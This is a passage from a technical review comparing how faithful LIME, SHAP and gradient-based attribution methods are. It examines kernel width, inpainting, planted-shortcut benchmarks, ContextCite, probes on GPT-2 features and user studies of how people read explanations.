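| Missing patches | Tan and colleagues | Garreau and Mardaoui |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000001 | 0.995 |
| 10 | about 10⁻⁷⁰ | 0.50 |
| 19 | about 10⁻¹³² | 0.008 |

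Software that uses the cosine distance therefore shouldn't produce an R² near zero for this reason. Consistent with this, Tan and colleagues found that LIME became more stable when they widened the kernel or removed it. The instability is real, but their worst figures probably apply only to one version of the kernel.

Using more copies reduces the random error, but slowly. Garreau and Mardaoui prove a bound on the number of copies needed, in which halving the permitted error quadruples that number. The bound also grows with the seventh power of the number of patches and with e^(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At ν = 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷, so the bound is useless for choosing a sample size, and they concede that it is poor for narrow kernels or many patches. Far fewer copies can be enough in practice. When they explained a simple shape detector for handwritten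 digits, runs with 1,000 copies gave weights close to the predicted ones.

Tan and colleagues propose a better way to spend the same number of copies. Instead of drawing masks evenly and then discounting most of them, their method GLIME-Binomial draws nearby masks more often and counts every copy equally. Their kernel multiplies a copy's weight by e^(−1/σ²) for each missing patch, so it is enough to keep each patch independently with a probability of

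1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

With unlimited copies, this gives the same explanation as LIME. Tan and colleagues report stable results with only 200 to 400 copies at σ = 0.25. But by their formula, each patch then stays with a probability of 0.9999999, so 400 copies of an image with 20 patches would almost certainly all be the complete image. Identical copies produce a perfectly stable explanation with no information about any patch, so the stability reported at σ = 0.25 is hard to interpret. The method makes more sense at σ = 1, where each patch stays with a probability of 0.73.

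A second variant, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of masking it. It was also stable with 200 to 400 copies and had a higher R² than LIME. But like C-LIME, it estimates the average gradient, so its weights aren't more accurate estimates of LIME's weights.

### A kernel width that cancels a feature

Even with unlimited copies, the surrogate's weights can converge to misleading values. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) calculated the limiting weights for tabular data when the model is linear, so the right answer is known. By default, LIME divides each column of a table into bins at the quartiles of the data, and the surrogate's inputs indicate only whether a copy falls into the same bin as the original in each column.

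The analysis assumes that the values in a column follow a bell curve with mean μ and width σ. Each copy x has the weight e^(−|x − ξ|² / 2ν²), where ξ is the input being explained and ν is the kernel width. Weighting one bell curve by another gives a third, whose mean and variance are

μ̃ = (ν²μ + σ²ξ) / (ν² + σ²)

σ̃² = ν²σ² / (ν² + σ²)

If a is the model's slope for the feature, the surrogate's weight approaches

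β = −a·θ / [α(1 − α)]

Here α is the share of the third curve that lies inside the original's bin. To get θ, we subtract the curve's height at the lower edge of the bin from its height at the upper edge and multiply by σ̃². The formula means that β is the slope times the difference between the average value inside the bin and the average value outside it.

Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that a feature the model ignores gets a weight of zero, because the weight is proportional to the model's partial derivative. But the weight's other factor can also be zero. This happens when the third curve is centred on the middle of the bin, because its heights at the two edges are then equal. Changing the kernel width moves the centre, so it can give an important feature a weight of zero.

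Take a feature with a slope of 1 whose values have a mean of 0 and a width of 1. The input's value is 0.6, which falls in the bin from 0 to 0.674:

| Kernel width ν | Surrogate's weight |
|---|---|
| Very large | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.88 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 |

The model is the same in every row. The last weight is negative because 0.6 is close to the bin's upper edge, so most of the nearby copies outside the bin have larger values and higher outputs. The weight correctly shows that leaving the bin tends to raise the output, but a loan applicant who read it as "this feature counted against me" would conclude the opposite of the truth.

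The standard software measures distance slightly differently, by how many features have changed bins. Garreau and von Luxburg expect it to behave the same way, but for a linear model this kernel doesn't affect the average values inside and outside a bin, so its width can't make a weight zero, though the choice of bins still can. With three bins that hold equal shares of the data, the middle bin has the same average as the other two together, and every feature whose value falls there gets a weight of zero, whatever its slope. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extends the analysis to the default kernel and to arbitrary bins, and again finds weights proportional to the model's coefficients.

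These results are about linear models, but a ReLU network is linear around almost every input, so a method that can miss a feature of a linear model can also miss a feature of a ReLU network. Garreau and von Luxburg also show that the surrogate's error generally doesn't shrink to zero even for a linear model, because the surrogate takes only bins as input and its output therefore can't vary within a bin, while the model's output can.

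The kernel width still matters without binning. Gaudel and colleagues turned binning off and explained a random forest's prediction on the wine data. Raising the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. For the two inputs whose fit they plotted, R² never exceeded 0.6 at any width and didn't always improve as the kernel widened, so the analyst can't simply choose a large value. Text explanations seem less sensitive to the width. In experiments with linear models, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that widening the kernel changes the explanations little, but very narrow kernels make its theoretical predictions unreliable.

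### Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph with half its patches painted grey is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. The surrogate may fit the network's outputs on such images well, but we may learn little from those outputs about how the network treats real photographs.

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) describe a classifier that recognised a freight car with a probability of 0.832. The probability fell to 0.391 when they covered part of the car with a grey square, and to 0.003 when they greyed out patches of the background and left the car visible. A method that relies on these outputs would rate the background as more important than the car.

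They also ran LIME on 200 photographs, with 500 masked copies of each, and recorded the classifier's top label for every copy. About 20.5% of the 100,000 copies got one of three labels out of 1,000: jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood, a frilly grey mushroom. The greyed patches evidently form a pattern that the network classifies as something else. The probability of the original class is then often near zero whichever patches are missing, which leaves the surrogate little to learn from and makes the explanation depend more on the random masks.

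Grey paint can have the opposite fault and remove too little. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filled the hole in different ways. A classifier recognised 92.3% of the original birds. It still recognised 26.4% after blurring and 13.3% after grey filling, presumably because the outline helped.

Their remedy is an *inpainter*, a separate network that fills a hole with plausible content. With inpainted holes, the classifier recognised 8.9% of the birds. They put the inpainter into LIME, kept everything else the same, and compared the results on 2,000 photographs from each of two datasets:

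| Measure (lower is better) | LIME with grey | LIME with inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in locating the object, ImageNet | 28.05% | 26.55% |
| Deletion score, ImageNet | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Deletion score, Places365 | 0.192 | 0.158 |

The deletion score is the average probability of the class while the experimenter blanks out pixels, starting with those that the explanation ranks highest. The improvement in this score is the more relevant evidence of faithfulness, although blanking out pixels also creates unnatural images. Locating the object is a weak test of faithfulness because a correct explanation of the husky classifier would highlight the snow and fail the test.

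Inpainting also made LIME's maps more similar across five random batches of 500 copies, and the advantage was about three times as large with 150 patches as with 50. But plain LIME's maps were more consistent on pictures of birds and medium-sized objects.

The inpainter takes 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor, which adds more than three minutes to an explanation with 1,000 copies. It also brings a second network's mistakes into the explanation. When Agarwal and Nguyen removed a background and kept the bird, the inpainter filled the scene with stray feathers and beaks. Even a good fill-in changes what the weight means. If the inpainter can rebuild a missing part of a freight car from the rest, the class probability stays high and the part gets a small weight, even if the classifier used it. The weight then measures what the part adds to its surroundings, which is worth knowing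 but differs from the effect of hiding it.

### What a recent audit measured

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited LIME and SHAP on a dataset of 253 records and 83 features about malnutrition in Madagascar. One of the models was a neural network with three hidden layers, trained on only 208 records. For this network, they used KernelSHAP and audited 30 predictions.

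The robustness score compares the explanation of an input with the explanations of ten slightly noisy copies, where 1 means no change. SHAP scored 0.694 and LIME 0.738. The score can fall because the network responds differently to the noisy copies, but also because each explanation has its own sampling noise. Repeating the explanation on the unchanged input could have separated these two causes.

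The fidelity score needs more care. Ralinirina and colleagues replace the k highest-ranked features with their averages and compute

F = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without those features)| / |f(x)|

They interpret a score near 1 as a sign that the removed features were important. By this formula it means the opposite, since F is 1 when removing the features changes nothing. LIME's score of 0.984 for the top three features was therefore not the success that they describe. Subtracting each score from 1 gives the average change in the neural network's output:

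| Features removed | Ranked by SHAP | Ranked by LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 16.1% | 1.6% |
| Top 5 | 19.3% | 2.4% |
| Top 10 | 26.6% | 4.3% |
| Top 41 | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| Top 82 | 26.5% | 26.6% |

These figures suggest that SHAP is more faithful to the network than LIME. SHAP's first three features changed the output ten times as much as LIME's first three, and LIME's first ten hardly changed it. The audit's "Trust Score", the average of robustness and fidelity, is higher for LIME than for SHAP on this network (0.812 against 0.729), partly because the score rises when an explanation's top features have little effect on the output. Correcting the score would not protect against deception, because people can deliberately make both gradient and surrogate explanations misleading.

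This result comes from one small network on one small dataset, and the gap between the two methods was narrower for a version trained with more safeguards against overfitting (5.3% against 2.3% for the top three). Ralinirina and colleagues also didn't measure local fit, so we can't tell whether LIME ranked the features badly because of poorly fitted surrogates, sampling noise, or its bins.

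## Which is more faithful when both are tested on the same network?

Which method is more faithful depends on the test. In the example network at (2, 1), the gradient of the logit ranks x2 first, while a surrogate fitted to masks ranks x1 first. The surrogate does better if the test sets each method's top feature to zero, because removing x1 lowers the logit from 5 to 1, while removing x2 lowers it only to 4. The gradient does better if the test raises each top feature by 0.1, because raising x2 increases the logit by 0.1, while raising x1 doesn't change it.

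Han and colleagues saw this reversal between zeroing features and adding noise to them in predictions of both life expectancy and loan repayment. It occurred whether they altered the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked features. Anyone who claims that one method is more faithful than another therefore has to say how the features were altered.

### What each test design favours

Most comparisons use a *deletion test*, which removes features one after another, starting with the highest ranked, and averages the network's output over the process. A lower average is better. An *insertion test* starts from a blank or blurred input and adds features in the same order, so a higher average is better.

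Other tests use the scores themselves as well as their order. The tester removes random sets of features, adds up the scores in each set, and checks whether the totals correlate with the drops in output. LIME and KernelSHAP fit their weights to do almost the same thing, so a surrogate with a good local fit should do well on these tests. As in LIME's simulated-user test of 2016, this advantage is legitimate if the user wants to know how removing features affects the output, but it is little evidence of which method better describes the network's response to small changes.

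Deletion tests have the same problem as surrogates because they also run the network on damaged images unlike those it was trained on. If a classifier labels a half-greyed photograph a jigsaw puzzle, an explanation can score well by reflecting the effect of the damage.

Retraining reduces this problem. The tester removes the top-ranked features from both the training and test data, trains a new network, and measures how much less accurate it is than the original. Hooker and colleagues (2019) compared image classifiers trained on original and modified data. Madsen and colleagues (2021) followed the same approach with text classifiers. They found that a method's performance depends on the task, according to *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021).

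However, the new network can learn from whatever remains. Suppose two columns of a table contain the same number and the original network uses only the first. A correct explanation ranks the first column highest. When that column is removed, the new network uses the second and loses no accuracy, so the correct explanation fails the test. Retraining measures how much information about the target the data lose, rather than what the original network relied on. It also takes a lot of compute, since each explanation method needs newly trained networks.

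Bastings and colleagues note that earlier comparisons on text used human reasoning, gradients, changes in probability or surrogate models as proxies for the correct explanation, and made conflicting recommendations. They instead planted a shortcut in the training data, so they knew in advance which words a correct explanation should identify.

### Planted shortcuts in text

They used three datasets: short movie-review sentences (SST2), full movie reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. To each they added synthetic examples, amounting to 20% of the original data, in which invented tokens determined the label whatever the rest of the text said. There were three kinds of shortcut:

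- A single token gives the label.
- A token gives the label only if another special token is also present.
- Two tokens give the label by the order in which they occur.

Bastings and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on each mixture, BERT (a transformer) and an LSTM (an older type of network that reads a text token by token). On new texts that all contained a shortcut, every one of these classifiers was at least 99.7% accurate. Classifiers trained without the shortcuts scored 50%, which is chance, so the planted tokens must have determined the labels that the first group predicted.

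The score is *precision*: with k planted tokens, it is the share of them among the explanation's top k. The table gives averages over the three datasets. LIME uses 3,000 altered copies, and Integrated Gradients uses its best baseline for each type of network:

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
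|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient, mean of entries | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

On BERT, the gradient norm beat LIME in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, tied in one and lost one by 0.01. On the LSTM, LIME won eight and tied one. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradient is less noisy because BERT has *residual connections*, which carry values past a layer unchanged, but they didn't test this.

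When the shortcut has two tokens, a precision near 0.5 can mean that the method finds one and misses the other. For the LSTM on Wikipedia comments with a token in context, a user would have to read an average of 26 tokens down the gradient's ranking to find both.

The first two rows of the table come from the same gradients and differ only in how Bastings and colleagues turned each token's list of slopes into one number. If a token has slopes of 3 and −3, the mean is 0 and the norm is 4.24, so taking the mean can hide a token to which the output is very sensitive. Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021) had taken the mean, citing Atanasova and colleagues (2020), and found the planted token in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this poor result to the mean.

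Using the probability instead of the logit made little difference to the plain gradient, as expected with two classes, but it changed the results of Integrated Gradients. The choice of baseline also changed them. With an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients had the same precision on BERT as gradient × input in all nine cases. With BERT's mask token as the baseline, its average precision for single tokens rose from 0.43 to 0.80.

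A likely reason is that BERT rescales its embeddings to a standard size early on. If so, shrinking all of them towards zero changes almost nothing until the very end of the path. The gradients along the path then point in the same direction, so averaging them can't improve on the gradient at the input.

With BERT, long reviews and an ordered pair, LIME's precision was 0.44 with 100 altered copies, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.71 with 3,000. Replacing words with the token for unknown words usually worked better than replacing them with BERT's token for hidden words. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because the unknown-word token appeared in BERT's final training and the hidden-word token did not. Deleting words was worse on average than replacing them.

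This is the cleanest comparison of the two kinds of explanation, because the right answer comes from neither removal nor slopes. But Bastings and colleagues trained each classifier only once, and a planted token is a much sharper signal than most real evidence. Because the task only requires finding that token, the norm's score also doesn't suffer from ignoring whether a word raises or lowers the output. Nor does the near-perfect accuracy prove that both tokens of a pair matter equally to the network. Still, the norm of the gradient is a very good choice for finding suspicious words in a BERT classifier, and it needs one forward and one backward pass instead of thousands of forward passes.

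### Ten removal metrics on twelve tasks

*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) is a broader and more recent comparison. It tests explanation methods on images, text and tables with ten metrics, all versions of the deletion, insertion and correlation tests. It also proposes a new method, a network that learns to produce explanations, which came first or joint first on all twelve tasks. That is weak evidence of a general advantage, because the network is trained to make its summed scores correlate with the effect of removing features, which is close to what several of the metrics measure.

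The results for the existing methods are more useful here. For each task, Guo and colleagues ranked the methods on every metric and averaged the ranks. On the image tasks they compared 15 methods, so 1 is the best possible average and 15 the worst. DeiT is a transformer, and the other two networks are convolutional, meaning that they scan the image with small filters:

| Data and network | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | LIME | KernelSHAP |
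|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina scans, DeiT | 13.2 | 5.7 | 7.8 | 12.3 | 4.2 |
| Retina scans, EfficientNet | 11.0 | 12.3 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 10.9 |
| Retina scans, ResNet-50 | 12.8 | 12.2 | 4.8 | 9.9 | 12.1 |
| ImageNet, DeiT | 10.7 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 10.7 | 7.0 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet | 11.1 | 12.9 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 8.5 | 8.9 |

The plain gradient never beats LIME in this table, but Integrated Gradients beats LIME in five of the six rows. Gradient × input does much better than LIME on DeiT and worse on both convolutional networks. It also did badly on BERT, which is a transformer like DeiT, so the DeiT result doesn't show that gradient × input suits transformers in general. On the six text and tabular tasks, LIME and the plain gradient each won three times.

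Guo and colleagues gave LIME and KernelSHAP only ten samples per explanation, although they divided each image into 196 patches. Ten outputs can't determine 196 weights, so these results probably understate what surrogates can do. In their test on IMDB reviews with an LSTM, for example, the plain gradient had a better average rank than LIME (5.2 against 7.7). LIME did better in Bastings and colleagues' planted-shortcut test, which used the same data and type of network but up to 3,000 samples per explanation.

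Average ranks can also exaggerate tiny differences. In a task that predicts a person's age group from health data, all eight existing methods had a deletion score of 0.875, and several other scores were identical too, but their average ranks still ranged from 2.8 to 4.7. In the detailed results, the scores listed for DeiT on ImageNet are mistakenly a copy of those for EfficientNet on retina scans, so readers can't check the ranks in that row.

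### When deletion and insertion disagree

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the individual scores are more revealing than the ranks. The times are for explaining one image:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.115 | 0.365 | 9.3 |
| Gradient × input | 0.101 | 0.373 | 3.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.078 | 0.368 | 110.6 |
| LIME | 0.169 | 0.562 | 137.3 |
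| KernelSHAP | 0.164 | 0.435 | 69.6 |

All three gradient methods beat both surrogates at deletion but lose to both at insertion. Both tests use the same network and photographs, and both involve removing or restoring parts of the image, so even the distinction between large and small changes doesn't explain this reversal.

Two further metrics suggest an explanation. Both remove parts until the prediction changes markedly and average the output along the way, but one removes the highest-ranked parts first and the other the lowest-ranked. If the ranking is good, the first average should be much lower than the second. The averages are 0.280 and 0.498 for LIME, and 0.220 and 0.268 for the plain gradient, so the order of removal makes little difference for the gradient.

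A plausible reason is that the gradient's ranking is scattered across the image. Removing scattered pieces quickly makes any photograph hard to recognise, whether or not those pieces mattered most, and this may account for much of the gradient's good deletion score. LIME's ranking may keep neighbouring parts together, which would help at insertion by restoring a recognisable region early. Guo and colleagues didn't test this, but the narrow gap between 0.220 and 0.268 is a reason not to rely on a good deletion score alone.

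The times allow only a rough comparison. The gradient and gradient × input require the same two passes, so the gap between 9.3 and 3.4 milliseconds must come from the software or the measurement. Using only ten samples also makes LIME look fast. If its time grew in proportion to the sample count, 1,000 samples would take about 14 seconds per photograph, over a hundred times as long as Integrated Gradients took.

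### Two networks of the same size

The result can depend on the type of network, even when the data and the test are the same. In *On the explainability of max-plus neural networks*, Enaieh, Fercoq and García Pedrero (2026) trained two networks to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays of 28 by 28 pixels. One was an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer. The other was a *max-plus network*, which replaces most sums with maxima and minima, so a single hidden unit determines the score of each class. Both had 40,818 parameters.

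Enaieh and colleagues greyed out pixels from the highest ranked down and used the average probability of the predicted class as the score. They had adjusted both networks to average 0.8 on intact images, so a score near 0.8 means that removing the supposedly important pixels had little effect. They regard a score near 0.5 as a sign that the network could no longer classify the image.

| Network | SHAP score | Integrated Gradients score | SHAP, seconds per image | Integrated Gradients, seconds per image |
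|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU network | 0.504 | 0.402 | 0.110 | 0.005 |
| Max-plus network | 0.559 | 0.736 | 0.220 | 0.010 |

On the ordinary network, both methods found pixels that mattered. Integrated Gradients scored 0.402 and SHAP scored 0.504, but which score is better depends on whether lower is always better or 0.5 is the target. Integrated Gradients was also 22 times faster. On the max-plus network, Integrated Gradients hardly beat an explanation that finds nothing. One unit determines each output score in that network, so most slopes are zero at any point and Integrated Gradients marks too few pixels. SHAP uses only the network's outputs, so the zero slopes don't affect it.

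Gradients work well for little computation when many features have informative slopes, but in a network built from maxima and minima, most features have none. The experiment isolates this condition, although its X-rays are tiny and few people use max-plus networks. Enaieh and colleagues also propose a measure designed for these networks, which scored 0.540 in 0.005 seconds, so an explanation that uses the network's internals can still work there if it doesn't depend on slopes.

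### Sentences in a language model's context

When a language model answers a question from supplied documents, a reader may want to know which of their sentences led to a particular statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fits a linear surrogate for this purpose. It deletes random sets of sentences, with every set equally likely, and records the probability that the model would generate the same response. It then fits the surrogate to the log-odds of that probability, using the lasso to keep most weights at zero.

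The surrogate's weights are meant to show which sentences caused the model to write a statement. An ordinary citation points to a sentence that supports the statement, which may not be one that caused it. For example, if the model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, the surrogate should give that sentence a large weight even though nothing in the document supports the claim.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Fitting the surrogate took only 32 shortened versions of the text. Normally 32 results can't determine 98 weights, but the lasso can estimate them when only a few sentences matter, and in this example only two did. Removing both sentences changed the log-odds by about the sum of the changes from removing each one alone, so a linear model was adequate.

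Cohen-Wang and colleagues also measured the surrogate's error on shortened texts that they hadn't used to fit it, for both summarization and question answering. With few samples, the lasso was more accurate than ordinary least squares. Such a check is useful for any surrogate. Han and colleagues know of no LIME software that sets copies aside for it, so LIME can overfit a small sample without the user noticing.

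For their main comparison, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used responses from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini to up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. One baseline, the *gradient norm*, measures how sensitive the log-probability of the response is to the embeddings of each sentence. Another removes one sentence at a time, and a third adds up the model's attention to each sentence. There are two scores:

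- the drop in the response's log-probability after removing the k highest-ranked sentences,
- the rank correlation between the summed scores of the sentences that remain and the actual probability of the response, over random removals.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that the surrogate effectively identifies the sentences behind a response. Both scores measure the effect of removing sentences, and the second is nearly the surrogate's training task applied to new samples. The gradient norm is also at a disadvantage because it has no sign, so it treats a sentence that made the response less likely as if the sentence had made it more likely.

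The tests therefore can't establish that the gradient misdescribes the model's response to small changes. But removing sentences from a document is a much more natural test than removing patches from a photograph, because a document with some sentences missing is usually still readable. A reader who asks where a claim came from also wants to know whether the model would have made it without a particular sentence. A surrogate fitted to removals answers that question better than the gradient does, as long as the surrogate fits the model well.

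ContextCite also takes more computation than the gradient norm, which needs one forward and one backward pass. The Antarctica example took 32 forward passes, though removing each sentence separately would have taken 98. Removing sentences one at a time also misses a fact that occurs in two of them, whereas random removal sometimes deletes both. Like LIME, ContextCite doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it does require the probability of the response, which users of a text-only interface don't get.

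Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the method to select the most relevant sentences. When the model answered again from only those sentences, question answering improved on several benchmarks.

### Features inside a language model

All these tests evaluate explanations of an output in terms of the input. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) instead examined features inside a model. It used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites an internal vector as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

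Xie and Al-Moubayed used these features to train two small classifiers, called *probes*, to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones. One was linear, and the other, a neural network with 32 hidden units, used 116 of the 32,768 features. They explained each probe's output, then checked the explanations by increasing one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measuring the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

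They separated two questions. *Importance* is the rank correlation between the size of the scores and the size of the measured effects. *Direction* is the same correlation with the signs included, so it is high if features with positive scores push the model towards "wonderful". An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests:

| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
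|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Neural | Size of first-layer weights | −0.011 | (has no sign) |

For the linear probe, the first three methods give identical scores because they all multiply a feature's weight by its distance from a baseline. The study includes no surrogate fitted to altered copies, so for the linear probe it compares these contributions with the gradient, which is the weight alone. Contributions did better on importance, and the gradient did better on direction.

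The poor result for contributions on direction may be mostly an effect of averaging. For the linear probe, the average score of a feature is

weight × (mean activation in the 2,000 test sentences − mean activation in 100 background sentences)

Both groups of sentences are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference in brackets, including its sign, is mostly due to chance. Multiplying the weight by this difference makes the sign of the product mostly random too, so the average score would predict direction badly even if the probe were perfect. The experiment adds a positive amount to each feature, so the sign of the weight alone should predict the direction of the result.

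The scores for individual sentences support this reading. If a feature is active in a sentence, its activation usually exceeds the average, so its score keeps the sign of the weight. Xie and Al-Moubayed removed active features in 100 sentences and found that, on the linear probe, the directional correlation was 0.14 with each sentence's own SHAP scores and −0.31 with the averaged scores. On the neural probe, it was 0.09 and −0.44. The averaged scores did better for importance on the neural probe, at 0.37 against 0.08, so neither kind of score is best for both direction and importance.

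In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the sentiment of a sentence by adding a short clause such as "it was" followed by an emotional word, or by deleting its only emotional word. The explanation should then rank features whose activation changed above randomly chosen ones. The score is the chance that it ranks a changed feature above a random one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After an addition, SHAP scored 0.79 and the probe weights 0.61. After a deletion, SHAP scored 0.52 and the weights 0.50. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, changing each too little to detect.

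These findings are fragile. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the main test with ten random sets of 20 features, none of the results remained significant after correction across all the runs. In addition, the explanations describe the probes, but the experiment changes GPT-2. A probe may use a feature that carries information about sentiment but has little influence on GPT-2's next word, in which case a faithful explanation of the probe would fail the test.

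The study still gives a good reason not to rely on agreement between methods. On the neural probe, the importance rankings from Integrated Gradients correlated at 0.80 with those from gradient × input and at 0.62 with those from SHAP, but none of the three rankings correlated above 0.28 with the measured effects.

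## Can people understand and use these explanations?

As Ribeiro and colleagues argued, nobody can make sense of a raw list of thousands of slopes. LIME keeps its explanations short by grouping features into words or patches and showing only the K units with the largest weights. Neither step requires a surrogate, and both work just as well on a gradient.

### Grouping and shortening a gradient

To group gradient scores, an analyst can compute gradient × input for every pixel and add up the results within each patch. If the image has 50 patches, this reduces 50,176 numbers to 50, and the analyst can show only the five largest. The same method works for Integrated Gradients scores. In a text, the norm or the dot product already combines the slopes for each word into one score.

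An analyst has to add up the pixel scores in each patch before discarding low-scoring pixels, because discarding them first can change which patch ranks highest. Suppose one patch has 1,000 pixels that each score 0.01, and another has one pixel that scores 0.5 and the rest score zero. The patch totals are 10 and 0.5. If the analyst first keeps only the ten highest-scoring pixels, the totals become 0.09 and 0.5, and the second patch wrongly ranks above the first.

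Fitting a surrogate changes what the numbers mean. If we treat both features of the example network at (2, 1) as one unit, hiding that unit lowers the logit from 5 to 0, so a surrogate gives it a weight of 5. Gradient × input adds up to only 1 because x1 is saturated. Integrated Gradients also gives 5, without any fitting. A user may therefore have a good reason to prefer a surrogate's numbers to those of the plain gradient, though the length of the list is not a good reason.

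Gradient scores are also easier to regroup. The analyst can quickly add up the same pixel scores over different patches, but must choose a surrogate's units before running the network on the first altered copy. For long texts, this choice can require a lot of computation. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation by scoring whole sentences first and then splitting only the most important ones into phrases or words. It uses about ten altered copies per unit. For a text of 30 sentences with 20 words each, scoring every word would take 6,000 copies. Scoring the sentences takes 300, and splitting three of them into words takes another 870.

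### What a short list leaves out

When an analyst adds up the scores within a patch, positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose a patch contains a dog's ear, which adds 6 to the "husky" logit, and a strip of snow, which subtracts 6. The patch gets a score of 0 and drops out of the explanation, although painting over the snow alone would raise the logit by 6. LIME has the same problem if the two effects simply add, because it hides the ear and the snow together. The problem comes from choosing a patch that contains both features, however the analyst computes the scores.

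Cancellation isn't always a fault. In the two-sensor example, the second sensor is used only to subtract a disturbance from the first, and the scores of 4 and −3 add up to 1, the value of the brain signal.

Adding up magnitudes instead would give the patch with the ear and the snow a score of 12, so the explanation would still show it, but the reader could no longer tell whether the patch counts for or against "husky". Adding magnitudes also favours large patches. A patch of 1,000 pixels with meaningless scores of 0.02 and −0.02 would total 20 and outrank the patch with the ear and the snow.

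Shortening an explanation loses information when the evidence is spread out. If 50 words each add 0.02 to a score, a list of the top five accounts for only 0.1 out of a total of 1. Readers can't tell this from the list unless it also gives the combined contribution of the words left out.

### How many numbers can people use?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people understand a model better when they have fewer numbers to look at. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight feature values, and the two models made the same predictions for nearly all of them.

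Participants who saw a two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw eight weights did worse than the other three groups taken together, including the people who saw no weights. The most weights people could use in this task was therefore below eight. However, these participants had to multiply each weight by a feature value and add up the results. In a list of contributions, such as LIME's, the multiplication is already done, so people may be able to use a longer list.

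Understanding the model better didn't lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had followed the model. Those with the clear two-feature model followed it no more closely than those with the hidden eight-feature model. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and badly overestimated the price of one test apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who didn't.

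Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted participants from the odd layout. In the last experiment, they added a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared. The weights shown were always the model's actual weights, so an unfaithful explanation can't have caused the difference.

Choosing the better of two models is closer to the task that Ribeiro and colleagues gave their online workers. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people to do this for models that predict the price of Airbnb listings. In each of ten comparisons, participants saw a bar chart for each model with between 1 and 19 features. The models to be judged on New York listings came from either New York or Los Angeles data, so the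 New York model was the right answer. Some participants unknowingly got bars of random length, as a placebo. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for two versions of the data:

| Explanation | 19 numerical features | With 8 more features, mostly yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|
| Random bars | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Weights of a ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Weights of a lasso regression | 54.1 | 54.3 |
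| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

The number of features shown had no detectable effect. The placebo group scored 60.2%, even though random bars contain no information. The charts also displayed each model's error on the listing, and Dinu and colleagues suggest that people picked the model with the smaller error, which would have been correct in six of the ten comparisons. Compared with the placebo, SHAP improved accuracy by about 9 points on one version of the data and 3 on the other, while the ridge weights on the larger set of features reduced it. Without the placebo group, SHAP's 69.5% would have looked like a gain of almost 20 points over guessing.

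Brevity thus helps people who have to reproduce a calculation, but there's little sign that it helps them judge a model.

### Predicting what the model will do

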